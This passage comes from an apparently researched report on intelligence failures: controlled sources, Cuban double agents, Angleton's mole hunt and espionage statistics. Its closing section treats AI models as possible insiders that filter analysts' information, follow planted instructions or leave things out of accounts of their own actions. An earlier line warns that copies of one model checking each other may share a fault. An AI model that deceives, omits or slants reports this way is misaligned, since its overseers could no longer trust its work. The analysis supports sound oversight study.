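Dividing the first by the second gives about 3.9, slightly less than the factor for a single source known to be honest. The last column below is based on an assumed starting probability of 50% that the claim was true.

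| Sources, all affirming | Factor if independent | Factor with a 10% chance of one controller | Chance that a controller is behind the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.9 | 18% |
| 2 | 16 | 5.0 | 25% |
| 3 | 64 | 5.2 | 30% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 3.9 | 40% |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 2.0 | 67% |

The second and third sources help because honest sources seldom make the same mistake. Three honest sources would all affirm a false claim less than 1% of the time. With three sources, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the controller, and adding sources he would also control does not reduce it.

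The factor then falls because honest sources don't always agree, even when a claim is true. Ten honest sources would all affirm a true claim only about 11% of the time, but the controller produces ten affirmations every time. The more sources agree, the more likely it is that he arranged their agreement, which is then no evidence of whether the claim is true.

A sixth source from the same group would lower the factor from 3.9 to 3.4. A sixth source that the controller could not reach would raise it to almost 16. Cutting the chance of a common controller from 10% to 1% would raise the factor for the original five sources to about 32. Copies of one AI model that check each other's work pose the same problem if they share a fault.

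Disagreement among the sources can also be reassuring. If four of the five affirmed the claim and one denied it, the factor would be 64, because this controller never permits a denial, although a more careful controller would plan a few denials.

The result also depends on the controller affirming true and false claims alike. If he affirmed only false ones, ten affirmations would count slightly against the claim. Masterman feared something like this in 1944. If the Germans had stopped believing an agent, they might work out the real target by assuming that his messages were false.

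### The CIA's agents in Cuba

On 6 June 1987 Major Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer, drove from Czechoslovakia to Vienna and defected to the United States. He told the CIA that nearly every spy it had recruited in Cuba since the early 1960s had been a double agent for Fidel Castro. The newspaper columnists Anderson and Van Atta reported the claim in *CIA, Cubans in Looking-Glass War* and a related column, citing intelligence sources. Those sources also said the CIA had passed the agents' false information to Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan.

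"Nearly every" doesn't give a count, and other press reports of the time were more cautious. A Miami Herald article, which the CIA kept in the same file, referred only to "a number of" Cuban officials whom the agency had wrongly trusted. Aspillaga said he had taken part in at least 55 operations against the CIA, but this is not a count of agents, since one agent can feature in several operations. He also offered to name 350 people, but Time identifies them as Cuban agents abroad, not CIA recruits.

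The best-known count came 25 years later from Brian Latell, the former US intelligence officer for Latin America. *Castro's Secrets* (Coffey, 2012), a review of Latell's book in a CIA journal, puts it at more than four dozen. In the Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure*, the former CIA historian Benjamin Fischer put the total for East Germany, Cuba and the Soviet Union at nearly 100. That total presumably includes the KGB-controlled agents of the Ames years.

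Coffey writes that Cuban intelligence caught and turned many of the CIA's spies and offered the agency others who had been loyal to Castro all along. The difference matters because a turned spy might have sent honest reports at first, so the CIA could keep some of his early work, but it would have to doubt everything from an agent Havana had sent. MercoPress (2012), reporting on Latell's book, says that Castro ran the agents personally and preferred impressionable teenagers without a university education.

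The Cuban government soon confirmed part of the story. In July 1987 Cuban television began a series that showed American officials picking up packages in the woods outside Havana. Ten self-described double agents then held a press conference, which the Los Angeles Times covered in *Duped CIA, 'Double Agents' Claim*. The ten included a tuna boat captain, a sugar official, an employee of the Bank of Cuba and an airline inspector. Some had met the CIA as far away as India and Japan. One said the agency had given him a medal.

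People from so many workplaces could have looked like independent witnesses, as Pujol's agents did. Recruiting more of them would not have helped the CIA if Havana controlled the new ones too. They also gave Havana information about the CIA. The ten inferred from their handlers' questions about Castro's travel and health that the agency wanted to kill him. In 1963, according to Coffey, another double agent had persuaded the CIA to prove that senior American officials supported a plot to kill Castro. The agency sent a friend of Attorney General Robert Kennedy to meet the double agent.

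Bicheno, in *Spies of the Caribbean*, thinks the Cuban operation made the British one look like child's play. It lasted much longer, but its effect on American decisions is harder to trace than Pujol's on German ones. The published accounts describe false reports reaching three presidents but include no example of a decision those reports changed. Coffey complains that Latell never asks what the contest meant for either country's interests. Castro stayed in power, but his attempts to spread revolution across Latin America in the 1960s failed.

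Aspillaga's reliability was also in question. A former American counterintelligence expert told the Miami Herald that Aspillaga sounded "more like a cop" than a senior intelligence officer and might be misleading the CIA. If Havana had sent him, its television series would not have corroborated his account, because Havana would have controlled both him and the ten agents. A false defector might also have led the CIA to abandon genuine sources.

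The evidence favours Aspillaga's account, though. CIA sources told Anderson and Van Atta that the names and dates he supplied had convinced them. Castro recalled some of his agents abroad because Aspillaga could identify them, which would have been a large sacrifice for a deception. Several later defectors gave Latell similar accounts of how Cuba had fooled the agency.

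## The CIA mole hunt that trusted one defector

In the 1960s, the CIA accepted false agents sent by Cuba, while some of its Soviet specialists made the opposite mistake and rejected people who were probably genuine. They did so largely because of Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in December 1961. Golitsyn warned that the KGB had a mole inside the CIA and would send false defectors to discredit him. James Angleton, who had run the CIA's Counterintelligence Staff since 1954, believed him.

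In *Cunning Passages, Contrived Corridors*, Robarge (2009), the CIA's chief historian, thinks that Angleton was a useful voice of caution in an agency eager for Soviet sources until the early 1960s, but then spent about ten years pursuing moles and Soviet deceptions on very thin evidence. Angleton had good reason to suspect a mole, because Moscow had a long record of placing them and several Western operations had collapsed between 1959 and 1963. But his search relied on Golitsyn alone, with no intercepted message or second informant to guide it, and Golitsyn's claims became more extravagant as Angleton came to depend on him.

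The theory eventually covered world politics too. Angleton maintained that the Soviet Union's quarrel with China was a KGB deception long after other specialists had dismissed the idea. Critics inside the CIA called the whole theory the "Monster Plot".

### Yuri Nosenko

Yuri Nosenko, another KGB officer, first contacted the CIA in Geneva in 1962. He defected early in 1964, about two months after President Kennedy's assassination, and said the KGB had played no part in the murder. The timing was suspicious, and Golitsyn had already predicted that someone like Nosenko would come.

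The CIA confined Nosenko in April 1964 and held him for 1,277 days without charge or trial. He spent more than two years of that time in a windowless cell built for him. The officers mainly responsible for his case were Tennent Bagley, who had met him in Geneva, and David Murphy, the head of the Soviet division. Robarge lists the common claim that Angleton ordered the imprisonment among the stories about Angleton that are not completely true or cannot be proved.

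In 1976 the CIA asked John Hart, a retired operations officer, to review the affair. In his report, which the CIA released in 2019, Hart accused the questioners of mistranslating Nosenko, leaving out evidence and deliberately misusing the polygraph. He called parts of their treatment of Nosenko inhumane.

### How the theory absorbed contrary evidence

A memorandum of 25 March 1964 argued that Nosenko might not be a genuine defector, because he had supplied so little useful intelligence for a man of his training. Another CIA officer rejected this argument in a paper now on The Black Vault, a website of declassified documents. He wrote that three people in the clandestine service were qualified to make that judgment, and that nobody had asked any of them.

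Nosenko then gave the CIA a lead it could check, urging it to recruit two old friends: Vladimir Suslov, a UN official in New York, and Vasiliy Vakhrushev, a Soviet diplomat in Paris. The agency already had independent information that both men might be open to an approach. In July the Soviet division took the match between that information and Nosenko's suggestion as a sign that the KGB was offering the two men to the CIA. One of the CIA's agents had recently mentioned Vakhrushev, and the division wondered whether the agent was helping the KGB test the CIA's interest.

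Nosenko's poor information had counted against him in March, and in July his good information did too. These inferences cannot both be right. To see why, using invented numbers, suppose 100 defectors arrive and 10 are false. Leads from 72 of the 90 genuine defectors check out, and so do leads from 6 of the 10 false ones, because the KGB gives up some real information to make them believable.

| Result of checking the lead | Genuine | False | Share who are false |
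|---|---|---|---|
| It checks out | 72 | 6 | 8% |
| It does not | 18 | 4 | 18% |

Here a confirmed lead makes a defector slightly safer to believe, and an unconfirmed one makes him riskier. Someone who thinks the KGB prepares its false defectors very well could choose numbers that reverse both effects, but then an unconfirmed lead would count in a defector's favour. No set of numbers can make both confirmed and unconfirmed leads count against him.

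Bagley called his method "mirror reading", but Hart's team found no definition of it in thousands of pages by Bagley and his staff. In Hart's view, the Monster Plot "shattered the whole basis for confirmation". Intelligence officers normally test one source against others, but if Moscow might be directing all of them, they can't treat any of them as independent. The earlier example of five agreeing sources allowed a 10% chance that one controller ran them all. Angleton and his allies behaved as if that chance were close to 100%, which would make any amount of agreement uninformative.

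The mole hunters suspected other defectors but trusted Golitsyn. By their own reasoning, he too could have been a plant, sent to make the CIA distrust everyone who came after him. There is little evidence that he was, but the agency did not even give him a psychological assessment.

Angleton's secrecy also protected the theory. His staff claimed to know of a grave danger to the United States but never wrote a complete report on it. He told people selected facts, usually in conversation, and let only a few trusted colleagues see everything. Richard Helms, who headed CIA operations and later the whole agency, relied mainly on Angleton and Murphy for advice about Nosenko until 1967. The CIA study found that senior managers never received an accurate account of the case. Other analysts could not examine the staff's files properly until Angleton had left, and they then found no support for his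 main claims.

### Ruined careers and rejected sources

Golitsyn had described a mole whose name began with K and who was codenamed "Sasha". Peter Karlow, a CIA officer whose name fitted, had to leave the agency in 1963. The search spread to others who had worked on Soviet cases or recruited Soviet agents. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, some lost their jobs without adequate justification. Congress passed a law in 1980 that allowed the CIA to compensate them, and several received payments.

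Sasha was real. Robarge describes him as the only known Soviet penetration of the CIA while Angleton ran counterintelligence, and thinks Sasha did much less harm than the hunt for him. Golitsyn's lead was therefore partly true, which may have made his wilder claims easier to believe.

The mole hunters eventually came under suspicion themselves. The Stacks Reader's *The Shadow of the Mole* lists people whom CIA colleagues or KGB defectors named as possible Soviet agents, including Henry Kissinger, the CIA director William Colby, two former heads of the Soviet division and Angleton himself. Nobody proved any of the allegations. Clare Petty, an officer on Angleton's own staff, concluded that his chief was either a fraud or working for the KGB. Petty had reasoned much as Angleton did. If a mole had damaged the CIA's work against Moscow, the man who had done most to obstruct that work was a natural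 suspect.

Angleton also turned away defectors. According to a Bangor Daily News review of *Cold Warrior*, Tom Mangold's book about him, Angleton claimed to have rejected at least 22 Soviets as double agents. Mangold says the CIA and FBI later established that all of them were genuine. Robarge calls the book the most thoroughly researched study of Angleton but also a "prosecution's brief" that resolves every doubt against him, so Mangold's claim deserves some caution.

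The effect on operations against the Soviet Union is harder to measure. Hart's team had no time to go through the many relevant case files, and the officers it interviewed disagreed. Murphy said that he had kept pushing for new cases despite his doubts about Nosenko. The division did occasionally try to approach Suslov and Vakhrushev. When Helms asked in November 1964 why it was pursuing Vakhrushev if the KGB was offering him, Bagley and a colleague replied that they could separate the good information from the bad. Helms pointed out that they had already spent months trying to do that with Nosenko.

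In October 1968 the CIA's Inspector General strongly criticised the division's work between 1964 and 1967 and blamed its preoccupation with Nosenko. Several senior officers told Hart that the theory had set back the agency's Soviet work by years. Robarge, however, does not fully accept the claim that Angleton shut down Soviet operations, though the evidence supports the conclusion that some of them slowed seriously.

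The CIA could not easily replace the volunteers it turned away, because almost all its important human sources on Soviet and Warsaw Pact military plans between 1949 and 1970 had volunteered. Yet volunteers were the people Angleton distrusted most. He even alleged that Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel whose reports the CIA still valued in 1976, was spreading disinformation. Helms and another senior officer, John Maury, resisted this claim. According to Hart, nobody knows how many more Soviet sources the CIA might have gained by treating volunteers better.

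### Whether Nosenko was genuine

The Soviet division wrote two long studies against Nosenko, in February 1967 and February 1968. By then Helms had begun to doubt the advice he was getting and ordered a new inquiry. In 1968 the CIA's Office of Security concluded that Nosenko was genuine, and the agency later employed him as a consultant. Hart's team of five spent about six months on the case and reached the same conclusion.

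Hart argued that the supposed plot made little sense for the KGB. Moscow had often recruited foreigners to spy on their own governments, but it had never been known to infiltrate a major non-communist government with an acknowledged Soviet citizen, least of all a career intelligence officer. A false defector would also have had to withstand years of questioning by people who knew the KGB well.

Bagley never accepted this. His 885-page report on the anomalies in Nosenko's story was known as the "Thousand Pager", according to The Washington Times (2007). In his book *Spy Wars* (2007), he argued that the KGB had sent Nosenko in 1962 to protect spies already inside American intelligence. In his view, Nosenko's reappearance after Kennedy's death was a risky change to that existing operation. Bagley challenged Nosenko's defenders with 20 questions about the case and claimed that a single "no" would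 discredit Nosenko. He also denied that Angleton and Golitsyn had talked him out of an early belief in Nosenko.

Some of the anomalies were real. Nosenko later admitted that he had exaggerated his rank and invented a telegram recalling him to Moscow. The CIA gave the House committee investigating Kennedy's assassination the studies on both sides, according to a memorandum also held by The Black Vault. In 1979 the committee concluded that Nosenko had lied about the accused assassin, Lee Harvey Oswald, but it could not decide whether he was a genuine defector.

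Whether Nosenko lied and whether he was a false defector are separate questions. A real defector may lie to seem more important, especially if he fears that the CIA will send him back, and a false defector with professional preparation might have told a tidier story. The Washington Times considers a 1987 article by Richards Heuer, a longtime CIA officer, the best published rebuttal of Bagley apart from a book by Hart. The dispute was still risky for those involved years after Nosenko's release. *Remembering Richards J Heuer* recounts that in 1975 Heuer feared his position on it would block his promotion in operations.

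The Cipher Brief's *Book Review* of a later work on Bagley maintains that serious questions remain. Robarge does not think outsiders can settle the dispute until the CIA releases the original case files, because Bagley and Hart give incompatible accounts of the same events. Cleveland Cram, a retired officer, spent six years writing a 12-volume history of Angleton's staff, which was also still secret when The Intercept's *The Complex Legacy of CIA Counterintelligence Chief James Angleton* (2018) described it.

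On the public evidence, Nosenko was probably genuine. Bagley can explain many oddities in Nosenko's story, but at important points he relies on former KGB officers he does not name. Even if Bagley was right about Nosenko, the imprisonment would still be unjustified, and the argument about Suslov and Vakhrushev would still fail.

### Philby's influence on Angleton

A common explanation for Angleton's suspicion is that his friend Kim Philby had betrayed him. Robarge accepts part of this explanation, writing that Philby's flight to Moscow in January 1963 "certainly reinforced" Angleton's belief that the Soviets had penetrated Western intelligence everywhere.

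However, Golitsyn had arrived more than a year before Philby fled, and Hart found that Angleton's ideas strongly influenced Bagley by mid-1962. The CIA had also suspected Philby since 1951, but Robarge dates the start of the damaging phase of Angleton's career to about a decade later. Angleton might have refused to believe his friend was guilty until Philby fled, but in that case the shock came too late to explain why he first trusted Golitsyn.

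His wartime service is at least as good an explanation as Philby's influence. As a young officer in London he knew about the Double Cross operation, which showed that one service could secretly control another's agents, and about the deception plan for Normandy. Robarge considers their success one reason Angleton later believed in Soviet "strategic deception".

The CIA's own losses also mattered. In 1966 Leonard McCoy, a colleague who disagreed with the Monster Plot, tried to explain why Murphy believed in it by listing the failures Murphy had lived through, including the exposure of a valuable Soviet source and the discovery of Soviet agents in West German intelligence and MI6. The list did not include Philby, whose betrayal probably made Angleton harder to dissuade, but others did not need it to reach the same conclusions.

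### The reaction against Angleton

Colby dismissed Angleton in December 1974, after the New York Times exposed CIA operations against Americans at home. According to the CIA's *Of Moles and Molehunters*, Angleton spent part of his time at headquarters over the next six months introducing his successors to Golitsyn. But opinion in the agency quickly turned against him. Just over ten years later, Ames began to betray the CIA's Soviet sources, and for years the agency was slow to look for a traitor among its own staff.

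The Senate committee's 1994 report connected the two failures only "in part", finding that resentment of Angleton had undermined counterintelligence, particularly in the Soviet division, where Ames worked. A comment article in the Los Angeles Times (1994) said that counterintelligence and security had become dead-end postings where the CIA dumped weak staff. The Washington Free Beacon's *Aldrich Ames and the Enemy Within* describes an officer in Moscow who came to think that the KGB controlled his agent and that there was a mole at headquarters. A senior colleague strongly advised him to keep this to himself, and he did while he was in Moscow.

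The FBI had not been through Angleton's hunt, but it was also reluctant to suspect its own people during the search that ended with Hanssen, so other causes must be able to produce the same reluctance. Besides the CIA's promotion system, the Senate committee blamed officers who saw themselves as an elite and confusion over which office was responsible for counterintelligence. Blaming Angleton's hunt also suited people under criticism, such as CIA director James Woolsey, who did so when he defended the agency over Ames.

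By the late 1980s the CIA's managers had received repeated studies showing that counterintelligence was weak, so they could not claim ignorance either. The memory of Angleton very probably made it harder to accuse a colleague in 1985, but it does not explain why the weakness lasted into the 1990s.

Hart's criticism of the CIA's practice in the 1960s suggests another reason the agency could move from one error to the other. The agency had no written criteria for deciding whether a Soviet defector was genuine and no set procedure for evaluating what he said, so each case depended on who was in charge. Angleton's dismissal removed one man's bad judgment but gave his successors no standard for telling a reasonable suspicion from an unreasonable one.

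## What the cases share and where they differ

Four of the seven cases involve moles and two involve outside sources. In the seventh, the CIA mole hunt, Angleton was almost certainly loyal but trusted the wrong defector.

The years in the table run from the start of the deception or misplaced trust until the service found out. For Philby, they start when he joined MI6.

| Case | Position | Functions compromised | Years before discovery | What exposed the problem | Effect on policy |
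|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philby and the Cambridge Five | Head of MI6's anti-Soviet section, later liaison in Washington | Counterintelligence, operations, liaison, advice to ministers (Maclean) | 11 to serious suspicion, 23 to a confession | Burgess's flight, then Flora Solomon's testimony | Weak: Philby's part in the Albanian failure is disputed |
| Ames | CIA officer who vetted Soviet sources | Counterintelligence, operations, collection, later analysis | Nearly 9 | Bank deposits that matched his meetings with a Soviet diplomat | Partial: marginal effects on weapons purchases |
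| Hanssen | FBI counterintelligence supervisor | Counterintelligence, operations, technical collection | 21, with two breaks | A file bought from a Russian source | None shown |
| Montes | Senior Cuba analyst at the DIA | Analysis, collection, policy advice | 16 | FBI clues that a DIA investigator linked to an old complaint | None shown |
| Curveball | Outside source | Collection, analysis, policy advice | About 4 | Interviews and travel records from Iraq | Firm for the 2002 estimate, uncertain for the war |
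| Enemy-run networks | Agents trusted by German intelligence and by the CIA | Collection, analysis, operations | Germany: not during the war. CIA: about 25 | Germany: nothing. CIA: a Cuban defector | Germany: probable, by strengthening an existing belief. CIA: none shown |
| The CIA mole hunt | Head of counterintelligence, relying on one defector | Counterintelligence, operations, collection | About 7 until the CIA cleared Nosenko | Reviews by CIA officers outside Angleton's staff | None shown |

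Curveball had the best-established effect on policymaking, though he had less access to secrets than any of the moles. This is partly because investigators could trace his influence by comparing the 2002 estimate with earlier papers to see what his story had added. They could not make a similar comparison for Ames, because the reports his victims would have produced were never written.

### Betrayal, fabrication and failure to check

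Several of the cases involved both a dishonest person and honest colleagues who failed to check. Ames betrayed the CIA and Curveball made up his claims, but in both cases loyal officers passed on the doubtful reports.

The difference matters for prevention because threats of punishment deter only people who know they are doing wrong. Hanssen said financial disclosure would have deterred him. No polygraph or audit would have stopped Angleton, because he had no secret allegiance to hide. He needed someone who had access to his files and enough standing to tell him he was mistaken.

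### Control over the checks

Some of these insiders may have survived because they controlled a check on themselves, but this does not explain every case. Philby fits best, since he handled the defector who could have exposed him, and Ames questioned Yurchenko. Hanssen could follow the investigators' progress, but there is no good evidence that he steered them. Montes lasted 16 years without any authority over the DIA security staff who interviewed her, and Curveball had no authority over anyone.

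Angleton controlled the checks on his own theory. His case suggests that such control is dangerous even when a loyal person has it.

Guards pose a similar problem outside intelligence. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) draws lessons for nuclear security from failures in armies, banks and other organisations. It cites a database in which guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. Guards may have had more opportunities to steal, rather than being less honest than other staff, but the figure is still a reason to doubt that adding guards always adds security. When officials reorganised Indira Gandhi's protection in 1984, they concentrated on attackers from outside, and two of her bodyguards killed her.

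Requiring two people to act together is safer only if the same pressure cannot reach both. At the Northern Bank in Belfast, the vault opened only if two managers cooperated. In 2004 thieves kidnapped both managers' families to force them to open it, and left with £26 million.

### Scattered warnings

In the Ames and Curveball cases, different people knew of different warning signs, and nobody put them together in time. Bunn and Sagan describe the same failure before the 2009 shooting at Fort Hood, Texas, in which Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, killed 13 people. Two offices of an FBI-led task force knew that he had exchanged emails with a suspected terrorist. Neither office was watching his messages, though each thought the other was.

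But sharing information would not always have been enough. Many of Philby's colleagues knew of the suspicions and refused to believe them, an investigator looked into the complaint about Montes but found no proof, and the Germans who received Pujol's two-hour transmission still trusted him. The CIA's mole hunters had the opposite problem and treated almost everything as a warning.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. In one study of insider computer sabotage, cited by Bunn and Sagan, 97% of the saboteurs had already worried supervisors or colleagues. The study covered only saboteurs, so it cannot show how many employees who caused similar concern never did anything wrong.

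Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, found that 80% of 150 known American spies had shown at least one officially recognized sign of concern, such as heavy debts or a drinking problem. They cautioned that such signs cannot predict espionage on their own, because many loyal people show them and spies are rare. Taylor and Snow (1997), in *Cold War Spies*, estimated that fewer than 1 in 100,000 people with access to secrets ever commit treason.

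Suppose a million people have access and 10 are spies. Eight of the spies show a warning sign. If 20% of the loyal employees also show it (an invented figure), the sign flags about 200,000 loyal people along with the eight spies, so about 1 in 25,000 of the people flagged is a spy.

The same sign is far more useful once investigators have a short list. The team that caught Ames began with 198 names. If one of them was the spy, about 40 people on the list would show the sign, and there would be an 80% chance that the spy was among them.

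### Where the evidence came from

As the table shows, the decisive evidence often came from outside the compromised service. But CIA officers helped identify Ames and later cleared Nosenko, and an investigator in Montes's own agency connected her with the FBI's clues. Nobody in wartime Germany exposed Pujol.

Despite these exceptions, in the cases where investigators did expose a spy or fabricator, they relied on evidence the person could not alter, such as Ames's bank records or Montes's old travel vouchers.

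Spies inside the rival service are an especially important source of such evidence. *Treason 101*, an undated American security-awareness sheet, attributes about half of the arrests of spies with security clearances to defectors or sources inside the foreign service. The sheet is meant to discourage would-be spies and lists no cases, so the figure is only a rough guide. Ames and Hanssen protected themselves by naming the Soviets who might have exposed them. If the figure is roughly right, they also removed people who could have identified other American spies.

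### Harm after the betrayal ended

Some of the harm lasted because officials had to reopen old judgments. The CIA reviewed about 900 reports after Ames's arrest, and a central claim in the Iraq estimate lost its support when Curveball was discredited. Hanssen is the clearest exception. He did lasting harm by causing deaths and exposing methods, but no published inquiry has shown that American analysts had to withdraw major conclusions because of him. The Week's *Spies, moles, and national security* lists a tunnel full of spying equipment under the Russian embassy among his disclosures. Replacing the tunnel would have cost money but would not have required anyone to rethink past assessments of Russia.

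Philby's exposure led colleagues to reopen old cases, but much of the later harm came from suspicion of innocent officers. The Germans lost the war before they could review what Pujol had told them. The damage assessment on Montes mainly covered lost secrets.

The mole hunt did further harm after Angleton's dismissal because he kept campaigning for his theory from outside the agency. According to the CIA's study of the affair, he wanted to show that his successors had misjudged Soviet operations and neglected their duty. His ideas attracted a following among academics and think-tank specialists, so removing him from his post did not end the theory's influence.

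### Cases that never became famous

All seven cases were discovered, and they became famous because the harm was severe, so they cannot show how often trusted people betray an institution. They are also a poor test of whether combining several functions makes betrayal worse, because damage to several functions was one reason for including them. A fair test would also include people in similar jobs who stayed loyal and spies whom investigators caught quickly.

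Richard Miller, an FBI agent in Los Angeles, belongs in the second group. He had worked in counterintelligence since 1981, and in May 1984 he met a woman who told him she was a KGB major. Taylor and Snow record that the FBI arrested him that October. Like Hanssen, he worked in the part of the FBI responsible for catching Soviet spies, but he was caught less than five months after meeting her.

Public records also miss many cases. Herbig and Wiskoff note that the cases of some identified spies remain classified, other spies escaped prosecution because a trial would have revealed secrets, and an unknown number were never found. Taylor and Snow excluded William Weisband, who had betrayed American codebreaking, from their 139 cases because he did not meet their definition of a traitor. PBS's *The KGB vs. The CIA* claims that the most important American traitor, who gave away the secret of the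 atomic bomb, was never caught. This claim is hard to test, but nobody can rule out an undiscovered spy as damaging as the famous ones.

Government policy affects the count too. DHRA's *Espionage and Other Compromises of National Security 1975-2008*, a collection of official case summaries, starts in 1975 because the government had prosecuted few spies in the previous ten years. Wood and Wiskoff (1992), in *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II*, found that reported cases doubled between the 1950s and the 1970s, and again in the 1980s. They thought more aggressive prosecution from 1977 might explain part of the increase. The choice of countries is also skewed. *Talking About Counterintelligence Now* (2024) notes that research on counterintelligence has traditionally concentrated on the United States, Britain, Russia and China.

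### How long American spies lasted

Herbig wrote the broadest of these studies, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), for the Defense Department. She grouped 209 Americans by when they began spying.

| How long they spied | Began 1947–79 | Began 1980–89 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Less than 1 year | 20% | 13% | 21% |
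| 1 to 4.9 years | 34% | 22% | 33% |
| 5 years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

Ames, Hanssen and Montes were unusual even among known spies. Many of the others were unsuccessful and poorly paid. Herbig and Wiskoff found that almost half of the 150 spies they studied received no money, usually because investigators stopped them before they could deliver anything.

Herbig called the fall in long careers "heartening". The fall may be real, but part of it is probably an illusion. Someone who began spying in 2010 and was still undetected in 2015 does not appear in the table, and could not have reached the bottom row before 2015. Late discoveries can also change the older columns. Marta Velázquez, who allegedly helped to recruit Montes in the 1980s, became publicly known only after Herbig's 2008 study.

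The share of cases that lasted five years or more rose from about a fifth of the 150 cases in the 2002 study to 27% (56 of 209) in the 2017 study, as one would expect if some long-running cases were discovered late. The comparison is imperfect because the later study covers more kinds of offence. Leaks and export violations made up a larger share of the recent cases, and a single leak may be over in a day.

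There is a similar dispute about why the authorities began to catch more spies during their first attempt at espionage. Taylor and Snow put the share caught this way at 23% for 1945 to 1977 and 38% from 1978. They attributed much of the increase to a 1978 law that let a special court approve wiretaps in secret. That may have helped, but many spies of the 1980s were young servicemen who made clumsy offers. From 1976 on, at least 16 people in Taylor and Snow's data telephoned or walked into the Soviet embassy to sell secrets, and the FBI caught them all. Another would-be spy threw a package of documents over the embassy wall, and the Soviets called the fire department because they thought it was a bomb.

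Such arrests are weak evidence of how well the FBI would detect an experienced officer. In the 2002 study, all but one of the Americans recruited by a foreign intelligence service passed information. Ames and Hanssen were volunteers, but Ames had official permission to meet Soviet diplomats, and Hanssen knew how the FBI watched those diplomats.

Routine vetting did not make up for this weakness. Herbig and Wiskoff found at least six spies who went through security screening while spying and kept their clearances.

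### How much the betrayals changed

These people may also have achieved less than their fame suggests. The New York Review of Books raises the question of how much spying and counterspying affected the outcome of the Cold War, and whether perhaps half a trillion dollars of American intelligence spending was worth it. If intelligence seldom decided events, betraying it could seldom have decided them either. The Soviet Union still collapsed, even though both Ames and Hanssen were helping Moscow in the late 1980s.

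The objection is strong against claims that one spy changed history, which the table's policy column does little to support, but it is weaker as an estimate of the danger. The nuclear plans that Hanssen sold mattered little because no attack came, but he could not have known that none would. Measuring harm only by its effect on policy also leaves out the Soviet sources who died because of Ames.

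## How far an AI system resembles a trusted insider

The spies and sources in the seven cases were all people. Since 2025, several writers have argued that an AI model with access to an institution's files can also be an insider, but they mean different things by the comparison.

### Three published comparisons

Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, an American military college, applies the idea narrowly. She treats a model that invents a fact as an accuracy problem and one that hackers can break into as a cybersecurity problem. She considers counterintelligence relevant when a model has trusted access, some discretion, enough influence to shape what the institution believes, and workings that are hard to inspect.

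She considers Philby the closest analogy because he worked near the point where information turns into judgment. A model that prepares an analyst's morning brief would be in a similar position. By the time the analyst starts reading, the model has chosen which reports to include and how confident the summary should sound.

Philby resembles an AI system only in part, since much of the harm he did came from warning Moscow. Montes is a closer match for a model that drafts assessments, because she weighed the evidence and wrote the conclusions. The loyal CIA officers who forwarded reports from Soviet-controlled agents are also a good match, since their readers did not know that anyone had filtered the material.

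Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by human staff. They start from the US government's definition of insider risk, which covers anyone who uses authorised access to harm national security, "wittingly or unwittingly". A model meets this definition because it can have such access and do such harm.

That conclusion follows almost automatically from such a broad definition, which covers both Hanssen and a clerk who emails a secret file to the wrong address. It shows that a model can cause the same kinds of harm as a person, but not that models cause harm as often or that defences designed for people will work on them. The memorandum's more useful point is that most American insider-risk rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so the programmes built on them may not cover software at all.

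Pistillo and colleagues suggest that this gap may make AI models riskier than human staff. But agencies do have other checks on AI. Graves lists several, including the National Security Agency's AI security centre and the Pentagon's testing office, though she thinks none of them assesses whether a trusted system still deserves its access. Most of the memorandum's authors work at Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models and therefore has an interest in the further testing the memorandum recommends.

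Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer, who wrote *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), come from the security profession. Martin used to run the British government body that advised on protective security, and Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and say the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person". They sort insiders by five characteristics, which the table applies to the cases in this report.

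| Characteristic | Among the human cases | In an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionality | Hanssen knew he was betraying the FBI, while Angleton thought he was protecting the CIA | The harmful act may follow from the model's instructions or emerge unplanned from training |
| External influence | The KGB paid Ames, but nobody directed Angleton | An outsider may plant instructions, or there may be no outsider |
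| Covertness | Montes memorised papers instead of taking them | A model may leave things out of its account of its own actions |
| Timing | Philby and Montes were recruited before they joined, Ames and Hanssen volunteered afterwards | The fault may exist at purchase, or appear after new data or altered instructions |
| Access | Ames could read files on every case involving Soviet intelligence officers | A model usually needs more material than any one employee |

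People and models may differ most in when they become untrustworthy. Martin and Mercer note that most known human insiders turned against their employers after joining. If a model's faults come mainly from training, they are present from the first day, so checking a model before deployment matters more than vetting a person before hiring. Later checks still matter, because a supplier may retrain or replace the model without the customer examining it again.

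They admit that many practices in the profession they draw on have little empirical support. They also say that an AI insider might be harder to detect than a human one. In their shorter RUSI article, *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, they write that AI insiders "will be harder to find". The more cautious claim is easier to defend, because investigators can examine a model in ways they cannot examine a person.

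### The access that agencies are giving AI

American agencies are quickly giving AI systems the access an insider needs. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced plans for AI "coworkers" in the software that analysts use. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), he said they would "help draft key judgments" and compare drafts with the agency's professional standards, but would not do the analysts' thinking for them.

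Those two things are hard to keep apart. A busy official is most likely to read the key judgments, and the first draft of a key judgment determines what the analyst then has to argue against. In the 2002 estimate on Iraq, whether to write "we assess" or state flatly that Iraq had biological weapons was a drafting decision.

Ellis expected that within a decade CIA officers would manage teams of AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. He also said the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as written "without human involvement", but Defense One's account of the speech does not include that claim.

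*CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, defending fast adoption: "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach". He is right that no such approach exists, since human officers include people like Ames. But that is a reason to compare the risks of AI with those of human officers, and it doesn't show that moving faster is safer.

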